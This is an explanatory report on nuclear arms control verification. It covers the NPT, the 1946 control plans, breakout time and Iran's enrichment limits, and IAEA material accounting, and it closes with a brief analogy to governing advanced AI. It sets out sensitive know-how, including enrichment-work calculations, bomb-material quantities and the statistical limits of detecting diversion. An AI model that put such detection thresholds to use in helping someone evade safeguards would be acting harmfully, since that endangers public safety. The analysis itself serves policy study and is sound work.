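# Verification and Enforcement in Arms Control: The Nuclear Weapons Ban as a Model for Stopping Violations

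## The nuclear ban and what it takes to stop a violation

Two treaties prohibit nuclear weapons, and the phrase "the nuclear weapons ban" can refer to either. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. About 190 states belong to it, and five of them may keep nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017 prohibits the weapons for every state that joins, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Most practical experience of catching and stopping nuclear violations comes from the NPT, which has inspectors whose findings can be referred to the United Nations Security Council.

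The NPT rests on a bargain between two classes of party. The United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear explosive before 1 January 1967. Everyone else joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main articles are these:

- Article I: the five may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them.
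- Article II: the other parties may not receive, make or acquire them.
- Article III: those other parties accept safeguards, the system of declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
- Article IV: every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy.
- Article VI: all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
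- Article X: a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

In the 1960s, some predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years, but today there are nine. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves for the low number, but Articles IV and X together leave an obvious gap. A state can develop a lawful civilian nuclear programme until it is close to having a weapon, then withdraw and quickly build one. Edward Ifft called this a dangerous loophole in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on who should judge arms control violations.

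The TPNW has neither such a two-class structure nor its own inspectorate. Its articles on how a nuclear-armed state would disarm under verification remain unused.

### The material

Inspectors concentrate on nuclear material because getting it is the hard step in making a bomb. Mined uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share to the 3 to 5 per cent used in most power reactors, or to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers generally want. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in weight, so separating them takes a specialised plant and a lot of time.

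The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a separate chemical plant must then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

A state that wants electricity may have good reasons to own an enrichment plant or a reactor, but the same equipment can serve a weapons programme. This overlap causes much of the difficulty in policing a nuclear agreement.

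### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Specialists distinguish verification from monitoring and enforcement, though in ordinary speech "verification" covers everything inspectors do. Ifft gives the standard definitions. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation. Verification is a judgment, which he places at the political level, on whether a party is keeping that obligation. Enforcement is what other states do to stop, reverse or penalise a breach. For example, filming an enrichment hall is monitoring, deciding that a gap in the footage amounts to a breach is verification, and imposing sanctions in response is enforcement.

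Different people collect the evidence, judge it and enforce the rules. Under several US–Soviet treaties, Ifft explains, inspectors in the field could record an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", which kept their visits calmer and left the verdict to governments with access to other evidence. Under the NPT, the IAEA's inspectors collect the data, and its Board of Governors (a group of member states) decides whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards obligations. The Board can report the case to the Security Council, which is the only one of these bodies that can bind states to act.

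A safeguards breach can involve diversion, which is the removal of declared material from its permitted use, or undeclared activity, which is work at sites or with material that the state never reported. For both, the IAEA measures the stakes in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the making of one bomb cannot be excluded. But many breaches, such as missed deadlines and faulty figures, have nothing to do with bombs. The IAEA's Board would soon lose its members' support if it treated each lapse as an emergency, so it has to distinguish careless states from dangerous ones, which takes time.

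### The plans of 1946

The goal of catching and stopping every attempt predates the NPT by two decades. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

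*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected inspection as the main safeguard, although its consultants had set out to design an inspection system. The report argued that peaceful and military work follow much of the same path, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant has to judge the owner's purpose. It cited an estimate that one enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments. It also argued that a purely policing body would fall behind the science and fail to recognise a new kind of factory, and that states that suspected one another would be tempted to start secret programmes in case their rivals already had.

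Their alternative was to take the dangerous activities away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium (another metal from which bomb material can be made), along with the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. States could still do research and run less dangerous reactors under licence, with material leased from the Authority.

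If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector doesn't have to prove what the owner of any other mine intends, because the mine itself is illegal. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light". Interference with one of the Authority's plants would be as clear a signal. By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests prohibits the explosion but not the preparations for it, and Ifft notes that evidence that a state is getting ready to test does not even justify a request for an inspection. Barnard and colleagues wanted a much earlier warning. One of their criteria for any plan was that its danger signals "must flash early enough" for other nations to act.

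The consultants were less convincing on what would happen after a warning. A state might seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and they conceded that any UN guard there would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities of their own. This would keep the others from falling behind, but it would not stop the seizure, and a race to build bombs would probably follow.

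The plan had two further weaknesses. If the Authority suspected a hidden site that it had no right to enter, it might first have to persuade a body such as the International Court, which would cause delay. The consultants also relied on "denatured" material, which was supposedly unfit for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

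Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, tried to settle what would happen after a violation was detected. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". States would set penalties in advance for offences that included possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without a licence and seizing a plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) observes that this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

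Baruch also wanted to remove the veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members objects, and the NPT later recognised those same five states as nuclear powers. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He thought that was too little time for a long debate.

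Acheson himself, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought the veto was a distraction. Wallace argued that once a state broke the treaty, the other parties would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever the Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe side with these critics. The criticism is persuasive when the violator is a great power, because only the threat of war is likely to restrain it. It is weaker when the violator is a small state with an ally on the Council, because a binding decision could cut off the violator's trade and supplies without a war.

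### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan that reversed Baruch's order of steps. States would ban the bomb at once and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state's domestic law would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have had to destroy any, and Washington found this unacceptable.

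Moscow had a similar complaint about Baruch's sequence. The United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working, but a survey of Soviet uranium would be one of the first steps. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could collect the information and then halt the process after giving up very little. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan that October as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

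Fairer terms might not have helped. The historian David Holloway, who used papers from Stalin's own files for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. After a scientific adviser warned in the autumn of 1946 that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification, Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway doubts that this showed any real wish for agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin expected the same of Truman.

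Ten members of the Commission voted for the plan on 31 December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of an official US history, the Soviet Union's stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made adoption impossible, and the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949.

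Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes and would have happened without some of them. Even with goodwill on both sides, inspections open enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets to a rival that already had the bomb. Stalin also did not want foreign inspectors in the country at all.

### The time condition

The NPT took the route that the 1946 consultants had rejected. States own the dangerous plants, and international inspectors check them. An enrichment plant is therefore no alarm in itself, and the other parties have to notice a violation, agree on what it is and stop it while it is under way. They succeed only if

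**detection time + judgment time + response time < breakout time.**

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, after deciding to break a limit, to get what the limit was meant to deny it. Detection time runs from the same decision until someone has evidence of the breach. Judgment time is how long the responsible governments then need to conclude that it is a breach worth acting on. Response time runs from that conclusion until their action halts the work.

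A hypothetical state has an enrichment plant and a breakout time of twelve months. Inspectors find the first solid evidence of a violation after three months, governments argue for four months about what it means, and the measures they choose take three more months to stop the plant. That is ten months in total, which leaves two to spare. If the state had first lawfully installed more machines and cut its breakout time to six months, the same ten-month process would stop the plant four months after the state had its material. Better inspection alone cannot fix this, because even if the evidence arrived on the first day, judgment and response would still take seven months, one month longer than the breakout time.

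In practice, governments can shorten the total time by preparing a response while they are still arguing about the evidence. Any of the three stages can also last indefinitely, because inspectors may never find a hidden site, a veto can postpone a judgment, and a state may put up with the sanctions. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about the neglect of this last stage in 1961, when he asked what comes after detection. A state that expects to be stopped may never attempt a violation, in which case nobody learns how long the response would have taken.

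### Why people concerned with AI study this model

Some researchers expect advanced AI to pose a problem like the one governments faced in 1946, when the same technology offered large benefits and large dangers, and rival powers were unwilling to fall behind. Zaidi and Dafoe chose the period because it is a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They treat it as a single case whose outcome a few chance events could have changed, and put more weight on how the participants reasoned than on their failure.

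Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between nuclear weapons and AI, several of which are relevant to the time condition. Private companies do most AI development, and the barriers to entry are lower than for nuclear technology, so a violation could begin in more places. The nuclear supply chain also appears easier to control without disrupting industry much. Cities had already burned by the time governments discussed the bomb, whereas the risks from AI can seem theoretical or fantastic, which would make it harder to reach a quick judgment. A state that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but they see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being worth having.

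## How long a violation takes: limits and breakout time

Many limits in nuclear agreements apply to activities well short of building a bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran capped the number of machines the country could use to enrich uranium and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep, although the NPT prohibits neither. Negotiators choose such limits to slow cheating and so lengthen the breakout time. To set them, they need to know how much material a bomb takes and how fast a given plant could produce it.

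### A bomb's worth of material

In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for losses in manufacture. Experienced weapon states have used less, but a beginner would probably need the full amount or more.

The IAEA also estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, the time a state would need to turn it into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and assembled all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time for transport and final assembly. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA set its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, to roughly match these conversion times.

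| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

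The goals determine how often inspectors visit, but they are not strict when measured against the time condition. A state that diverted metal just after a visit could in principle finish the parts about three weeks before the month was up. Even where the goal matches the conversion time, detection leaves no time for judgment or response.

Any slack comes from the IAEA's cautious assumption that a state has already built and tested everything it needs. A state that had not would need longer, but outsiders may not know how far its secret preparations have gone. The IAEA may also accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

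### Separative work

For uranium below 20 per cent, the range of 3 to 12 months is too wide for negotiators, who need to know what a particular plant can do with a particular stock.

Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge separates very little uranium-235, so operators link many in cascades. *Another Dirac* (Bernstein, 2010) traces the theory to the physicist Paul Dirac, who worked on isotope separation for Britain's wartime bomb project.

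Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The standard formula, which also appears in *Techno-economic Analysis of Light Isotope-enriched Elements for Lightweighting Applications* (2026), is

$$SWU = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$$

Here *P*, *T* and *F* are the masses in kilograms of the product, the tails (the depleted uranium left over) and the feed. Each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Since no uranium disappears, the amount of feed follows from the other figures:

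$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T}, \qquad T = F - P$$

Suppose a state wants one significant quantity at 90 per cent enrichment. It needs 27.8 kg of uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. If it starts from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves tails of 0.3 per cent, it must feed in about 6,060 kg. The three terms of the formula are then 49, 34,828 and 29,517, and the work comes to 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 units. The same calculation for two other starting points gives:

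| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | about 5,360 units |
| Low-enriched uranium, 3.67% | 1% | 930 kg | about 1,290 units |
| Highly enriched uranium, 60% | 20% | 49 kg | about 62 units |

Starting from 60 per cent material therefore takes little more than one per cent of the work. Counting atoms helps explain why. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of those 7 were lost, reaching 3.67 per cent would mean removing about 810 of the other atoms. Reaching 20 per cent would mean removing about 155 more, reaching 60 per cent another 23, and reaching 90 per cent only about 4 more. Nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade is already done at 60 per cent, even though that figure sounds like only two-thirds of the way.

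The result also depends on the tails. With natural uranium and tails of 0.4 per cent, the work drops to about 4,700 units, while the feed rises to about 8 tonnes. This is one reason published estimates differ even when they use the same assumptions about the machines.

### The limits of the 2015 deal

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The UN Security Council (2015) attached the text to resolution 2231. Before the deal, US officials estimated that Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Secretary of State John Kerry promised to extend it to at least a year, a pledge the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2015) expected to be his main selling point in Congress.

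USIP's *The Final Deal* reproduces the agreement, and the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) explains how its main limits on uranium worked together:

- For 10 years, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1.
- For 15 years, it could not enrich above 3.67 per cent.
- For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other forms.

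Iran had to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would yield less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year. Iran also agreed not to extract plutonium from spent fuel for 15 years.

The one-year breakout time can be roughly reconstructed from the uranium limits. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that an IR-1 had been delivering 0.75 to 1 unit of separative work a year. At 1 unit each, 5,060 machines would need almost 13 months to do the 5,360 units required when starting from natural uranium. The permitted stock, 300 kg of the gas, contains about 203 kg of uranium, including 7.4 kg of uranium-235. If Iran used that stock first, again with tails of 0.3 per cent, the total work would drop to about 4,400 units, which would take about ten and a half months at 1 unit per machine, or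 14 months at 0.75, plus the time to reconnect the cascades for higher enrichment.

The cap on centrifuges would have achieved much less without the cap on the stock. Heinonen estimated that breakout with 9,000 IR-1s would take six to seven months from natural uranium, but only three from Iran's large stock of 3.5 per cent material. The deal reduced that stock by 96 per cent. According to the Belfer Center, Iran went from having enough low-enriched uranium for six bombs, after further enrichment, to enough for a fifth of one. The 3.67 per cent ceiling was also needed, because 300 kg of much more highly enriched gas would have made breakout much faster.

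The policy scholar Alan Kuperman disputed the official figure, arguing that it assumed Iran would use only its 5,060 permitted centrifuges, when a state that had decided to break out would have no reason to respect that limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) notes that Iran's surplus centrifuges had gone into storage under IAEA monitoring. Inspectors would probably have noticed their removal, but that would not have stopped Iran from reinstalling them. If Kuperman was right, breakout would have taken less time than the official figure but would have been no harder to detect.

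The one-year breakout time was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response", according to Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, quotes him. The nuclear deal with Iran did not explicitly require a breakout time of one year, as an earlier edition of the briefing noted.

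Heinonen estimated how long each stage of the response would take. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, he expected the IAEA to detect it within two weeks at worst and its Board to need another week or two for formal action, which would leave most of the year. If Iran hid what it was doing, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are traces of material that laboratories analyse for signs of enrichment. He allowed at least two months for the first results and another month for confirmation, and thought governments might have only three or four months left to act. A dispute over what counted as a breach could use up many more months.

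### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits in steps, telling the IAEA beforehand. By June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran was enriching to 4.5 per cent with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. It had accumulated 1,088 kg of enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had dropped to between three and six months.

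In December 2021 an American official told reporters that Iran's nuclear breakout time was "really short" but would not give a precise figure (The Algemeiner, *US Sees Iran Nuclear Breakout Time as ‘Really Short’*, 2021). In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service.

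These estimates do not form a consistent series. Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb* cites a 2025 statement by US Strategic Command that breakout time had shrunk from 10–15 days to under a week, though the State Department had already estimated one week in 2022. Analysts make different assumptions about how well the advanced centrifuges perform and how quickly Iran could reconnect its cascades. A difference of a few days can double a one-week estimate, though it would hardly change a one-year estimate.

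Iran had added better centrifuges, but its stock of enriched uranium shortened breakout time more. On 17 May 2025 it held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to an IAEA report described in Fortune (2025). At 49 kg of feed for each significant quantity, that would be enough for eight. Even a plant with only the capacity the deal had allowed, about 5,060 units of enrichment work a year, could do the 62 units needed for the first in four and a half days and finish all eight in a little over five weeks.

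*Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) argued that Iran already had enough 60 per cent enriched uranium to make a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. The IAEA's definitions give this some support. The agency's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, whether the enrichment is 60 or 90 per cent, and about 42 kg of 60 per cent material contains that much.

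If breakout takes a week, the time condition fails even for an open violation. On Heinonen's estimates, the material could be ready before the IAEA's Board had taken any formal action. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and would have detected a move to weapons grade. That is a fair point about detection, but governments could have stopped such a move only with a response they had already prepared, and sanctions rarely work in days.

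State Department officials expected that a return to the old limits would restore less than the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to operate more advanced centrifuges. A state can ship its uranium abroad or put its machines into storage, but it keeps what its engineers have learned. Heinonen had warned in 2015 that research on advanced machines was perhaps the most important threat to the one-year margin. The deal's restrictions were also due to start expiring in January 2026, so the margin would have begun to shrink even if every party had complied.

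### Is breakout time the right measure?

In the debate over Iran, breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, still in the form of gas. The state must also turn the gas into metal parts and build a working device. At the time of the 2015 deal, US intelligence agencies thought these steps would take Iran a year. They assumed Iran could work on them while enriching uranium, so a finished weapon would also have taken about a year.

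By 2025 the two estimates differed widely. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that just before the war of June 2025, US agencies expected Iran to need nine months to build a weapon. The estimate for the material alone, made the month before, was less than a week. Confusing the two would have made an Iranian bomb seem about forty times closer than US intelligence believed.

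The National Interest's *Iran Talks* accepts this distinction but argues that enrichment infrastructure is large and relatively easy to target. Weapon work is easier to hide. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) claimed that it was already advancing unseen by inspectors, though the public US assessment that year was that Iran was not building a weapon. The extra months needed to build a weapon help other governments only if they can find the workshops or the material. They may not know where to act once weapons-grade uranium has left a known plant, which is a good reason to keep a separate estimate of the time needed to produce it.

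Critics also doubt that any state would break out for a single bomb. Brookings observes that one crude weapon makes its owner a target for attack before it has any secure means of striking back. A state that wanted several bombs would need more material and therefore more time. This argument was strong in 2015, when 5,060 machines would have needed roughly another year to produce enough material for a second bomb. It is much weaker now that the stock could yield enough for eight bombs in about five weeks.

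Breakout time also measures what a state could do, whether or not its leaders plan to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran's breakout time fell sharply in 2019 and 2020 while the State Department saw no sign of a decision to build one. It worries that a short estimate could be used to justify military action. But leaders can change their minds much faster than engineers can build an enrichment plant. War on the Rocks describes the limits as a way to ensure that other countries could detect an attempt and react to it. They would need time to do so whatever the leaders had originally intended.

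The most serious objection is that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. The Council for a Livable World counts North Korea as the only country ever to have broken out. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar quoted in the Iran Times, said that if Iran's leader decided on a bomb, "they're going to dig another hole under a mountain someplace." For Lewis, much of an agreement's value depended on whether it made a secret plant less likely.

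Limits on declared facilities also make a secret programme harder to hide, although the breakout estimate does not measure this. A hidden plant that starts from natural uranium needs about 5,360 units of work for one bomb and some six tonnes of feed, all obtained unnoticed. One that receives diverted 60 per cent material needs only about 62 units, so it can be far smaller and harder to find. By keeping Iran's stock small and its enrichment low, the deal forced any secret programme to be larger. It also gave the IAEA a right to timely inspections at undeclared sites, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* presents as part of the answer to a covert route.

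This protection depends on inspectors knowing where the declared material is. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the strikes of June 2025, and by April 2026 they had not been able to inspect the damaged sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA believes the enriched uranium is still in the country, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Until inspectors can confirm the location and condition of that material, any estimate of Iran's breakout time will be uncertain, however much is known about its centrifuges.

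## Accounting for declared nuclear material

A state declares what nuclear material it holds, IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they can count and measure, and the operator has to explain any difference. Nuclear Engineering International describes this accounting as the agency's basic verification measure, supplemented by seals and cameras. Accounting works well for material in separate containers, but at plants that process tonnes of plutonium as liquid and powder, measurement error can exceed the amount needed for several bombs.

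### One inspection cycle

The IAEA and the state divide each plant into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. The operator records every delivery and shipment, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA. Usually once a year, the operator stops work, clears as much material as possible out of the equipment and lists all the nuclear material in the area.

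Inspectors then check the list by counting containers, comparing serial numbers, using radiation detectors to test whether the contents match the label, and taking small samples for a laboratory. Laboratory analysis is more accurate than a detector reading, but it is slow, so inspectors use it on only a few items.

A visit establishes where the material was on that day. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals on containers and cameras in places such as spent fuel pools. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of the contents. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they have to measure the material again, which the IAEA could not do with Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025.

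Some equipment sends data to the inspectors' headquarters between visits. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors the parties sent to each other.

At the end of the period, the operator balances the books, and the IAEA checks at least some of the data for signs of falsification. The difference between the records and the stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

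$$MUF = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 490 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be powder stuck in the equipment, plutonium that went out with the waste, or a measurement error. A plant can also find more plutonium than its records account for. *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, notes that one reprocessing plant had a surplus of 0.6 kg that year.

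### How many items to check

In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per location. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) describes the agency's budget as static, and the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists budget constraints alongside a growing workload.

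In October 2025, the IAEA told the United Nations that it had drawn safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states, compared with 189 states for 2023. One reason for the drop is that the agency no longer draws conclusions for states that keep an outdated agreement meant for countries with very little nuclear material (IAEA, 2025). It is harder to learn how well the inspections went. Heinonen (2017) complained in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* that the agency's annual report had come to include less about whether inspections met their goals and more about finances.

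Since inspectors cannot measure everything, they check a random sample. Suppose a store contains 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the IAEA wants to notice the loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity. A thief would have to empty four cans. If inspectors test *n* of the *N* cans, any one empty can escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n/N*, and all *d* empty cans escape with a probability of about (1 − *n/N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to *β*, the acceptable chance of missing the loss, gives a standard approximation for the sample size:

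$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right)$$

With *N* = 100, *d* = 4 and *β* = 0.1, the fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, so *n* is 43.8 and inspectors must test 44 cans. An exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors never testing the same can twice, also gives 44.

The number of containers inspectors must test depends heavily on container size. If the same 200 kg were in 25 cans of 8 kg, one can would hold enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to test 23 of the 25. If it were in 400 cans of half a kilogram, testing 54 would be enough. Seals reduce the work further because inspectors need not remeasure a can whose seal is intact.

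The formula also assumes that a test always reveals an empty can and that the operator cannot predict which cans inspectors will choose. It doesn't cover small losses spread over many cans, because none of the cans would be empty. Inspectors therefore run quick tests on many items and precise tests on a few.

### Measurement error at a large plant

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium. In the middle of this process, the plutonium is in an intensely radioactive liquid that flows through pipes and tanks behind thick shielding. Operators can't count it in cans, so they have to estimate the amount from measurements of the liquid's volume and plutonium concentration.

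Each of the four quantities in the balance has its own error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the MUF (the square of its standard deviation, σ) is the sum of their variances:

$$\sigma_{MUF}^2 = \sigma_{opening}^2 + \sigma_{receipts}^2 + \sigma_{shipments}^2 + \sigma_{closing}^2$$

At a large plant, measurement uncertainty usually depends most on the amount of material flowing through. The Japanese plant at Rokkasho was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. An overall error of 1 per cent therefore gives a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Random errors tend to cancel out as more batches are measured, but measuring more batches doesn't reduce systematic errors, such as when a badly calibrated tank makes every batch look slightly too large.

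An expert group that advises the IAEA has recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, inspectors have to disregard any MUF below 1.645 standard deviations, which is 132 kg here. They would catch a true loss of 132 kg only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

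$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 80\ \text{kg} \approx 263\ \text{kg}$$

That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone took one, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were missing.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper on bulk-handling plants, which process nuclear material in loose form. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisited it. Miller's figure for Rokkasho was 246 kg, which implies slightly less plutonium than the round 8 tonnes used here. He thought it fair to judge safeguards by the IAEA's own detection goals and concluded that the agency could not meet them at large plutonium plants.

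GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding*, a report to the US Congress, had reached a similar conclusion in 1980, finding that adequate safeguards for commercial reprocessing plants did not yet exist. The IAEA had adopted a looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what instruments at a given plant could detect. Lyman notes that the agency had stopped mentioning this goal by 1991. Dropping it did not improve the measurements. Some people saw the change as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman suspected that it hid how poor the method was.

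### What monthly balances change

Closing the books more often reduces the amount of plutonium in each balance, and so the error. If the plant runs evenly through the year and the error stays at 1 per cent of what passes through, the figures are:

| Balance period | Plutonium processed | Standard deviation | Sudden loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
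| Month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

Monthly balances would therefore reveal a sudden loss of nearly three significant quantities, and weekly balances a loss of less than one. Miller reached the same conclusion about weekly balances. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so a plant that did one every week would hardly ever run.

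Near-real-time accountancy is meant to avoid this by measuring the material inside the plant while it is running. The table leaves out the errors in those measurements. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites an uncertainty of 6 per cent for one of the monitoring systems at Rokkasho. If the equipment held 100 kg of plutonium at the start and end of a month, and 6 per cent were the standard deviation of each measurement, the detectable monthly loss would increase from 22 kg to about 35 kg.

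A slow diversion is harder to detect. Someone who removed 8 kg over a year would take about 0.7 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation. If inspectors add up the twelve monthly balances and the errors are random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an annual loss of about 76 kg. But if the same systematic error recurs every month, the figure is 263 kg again. In practice the figure would probably lie between the two.

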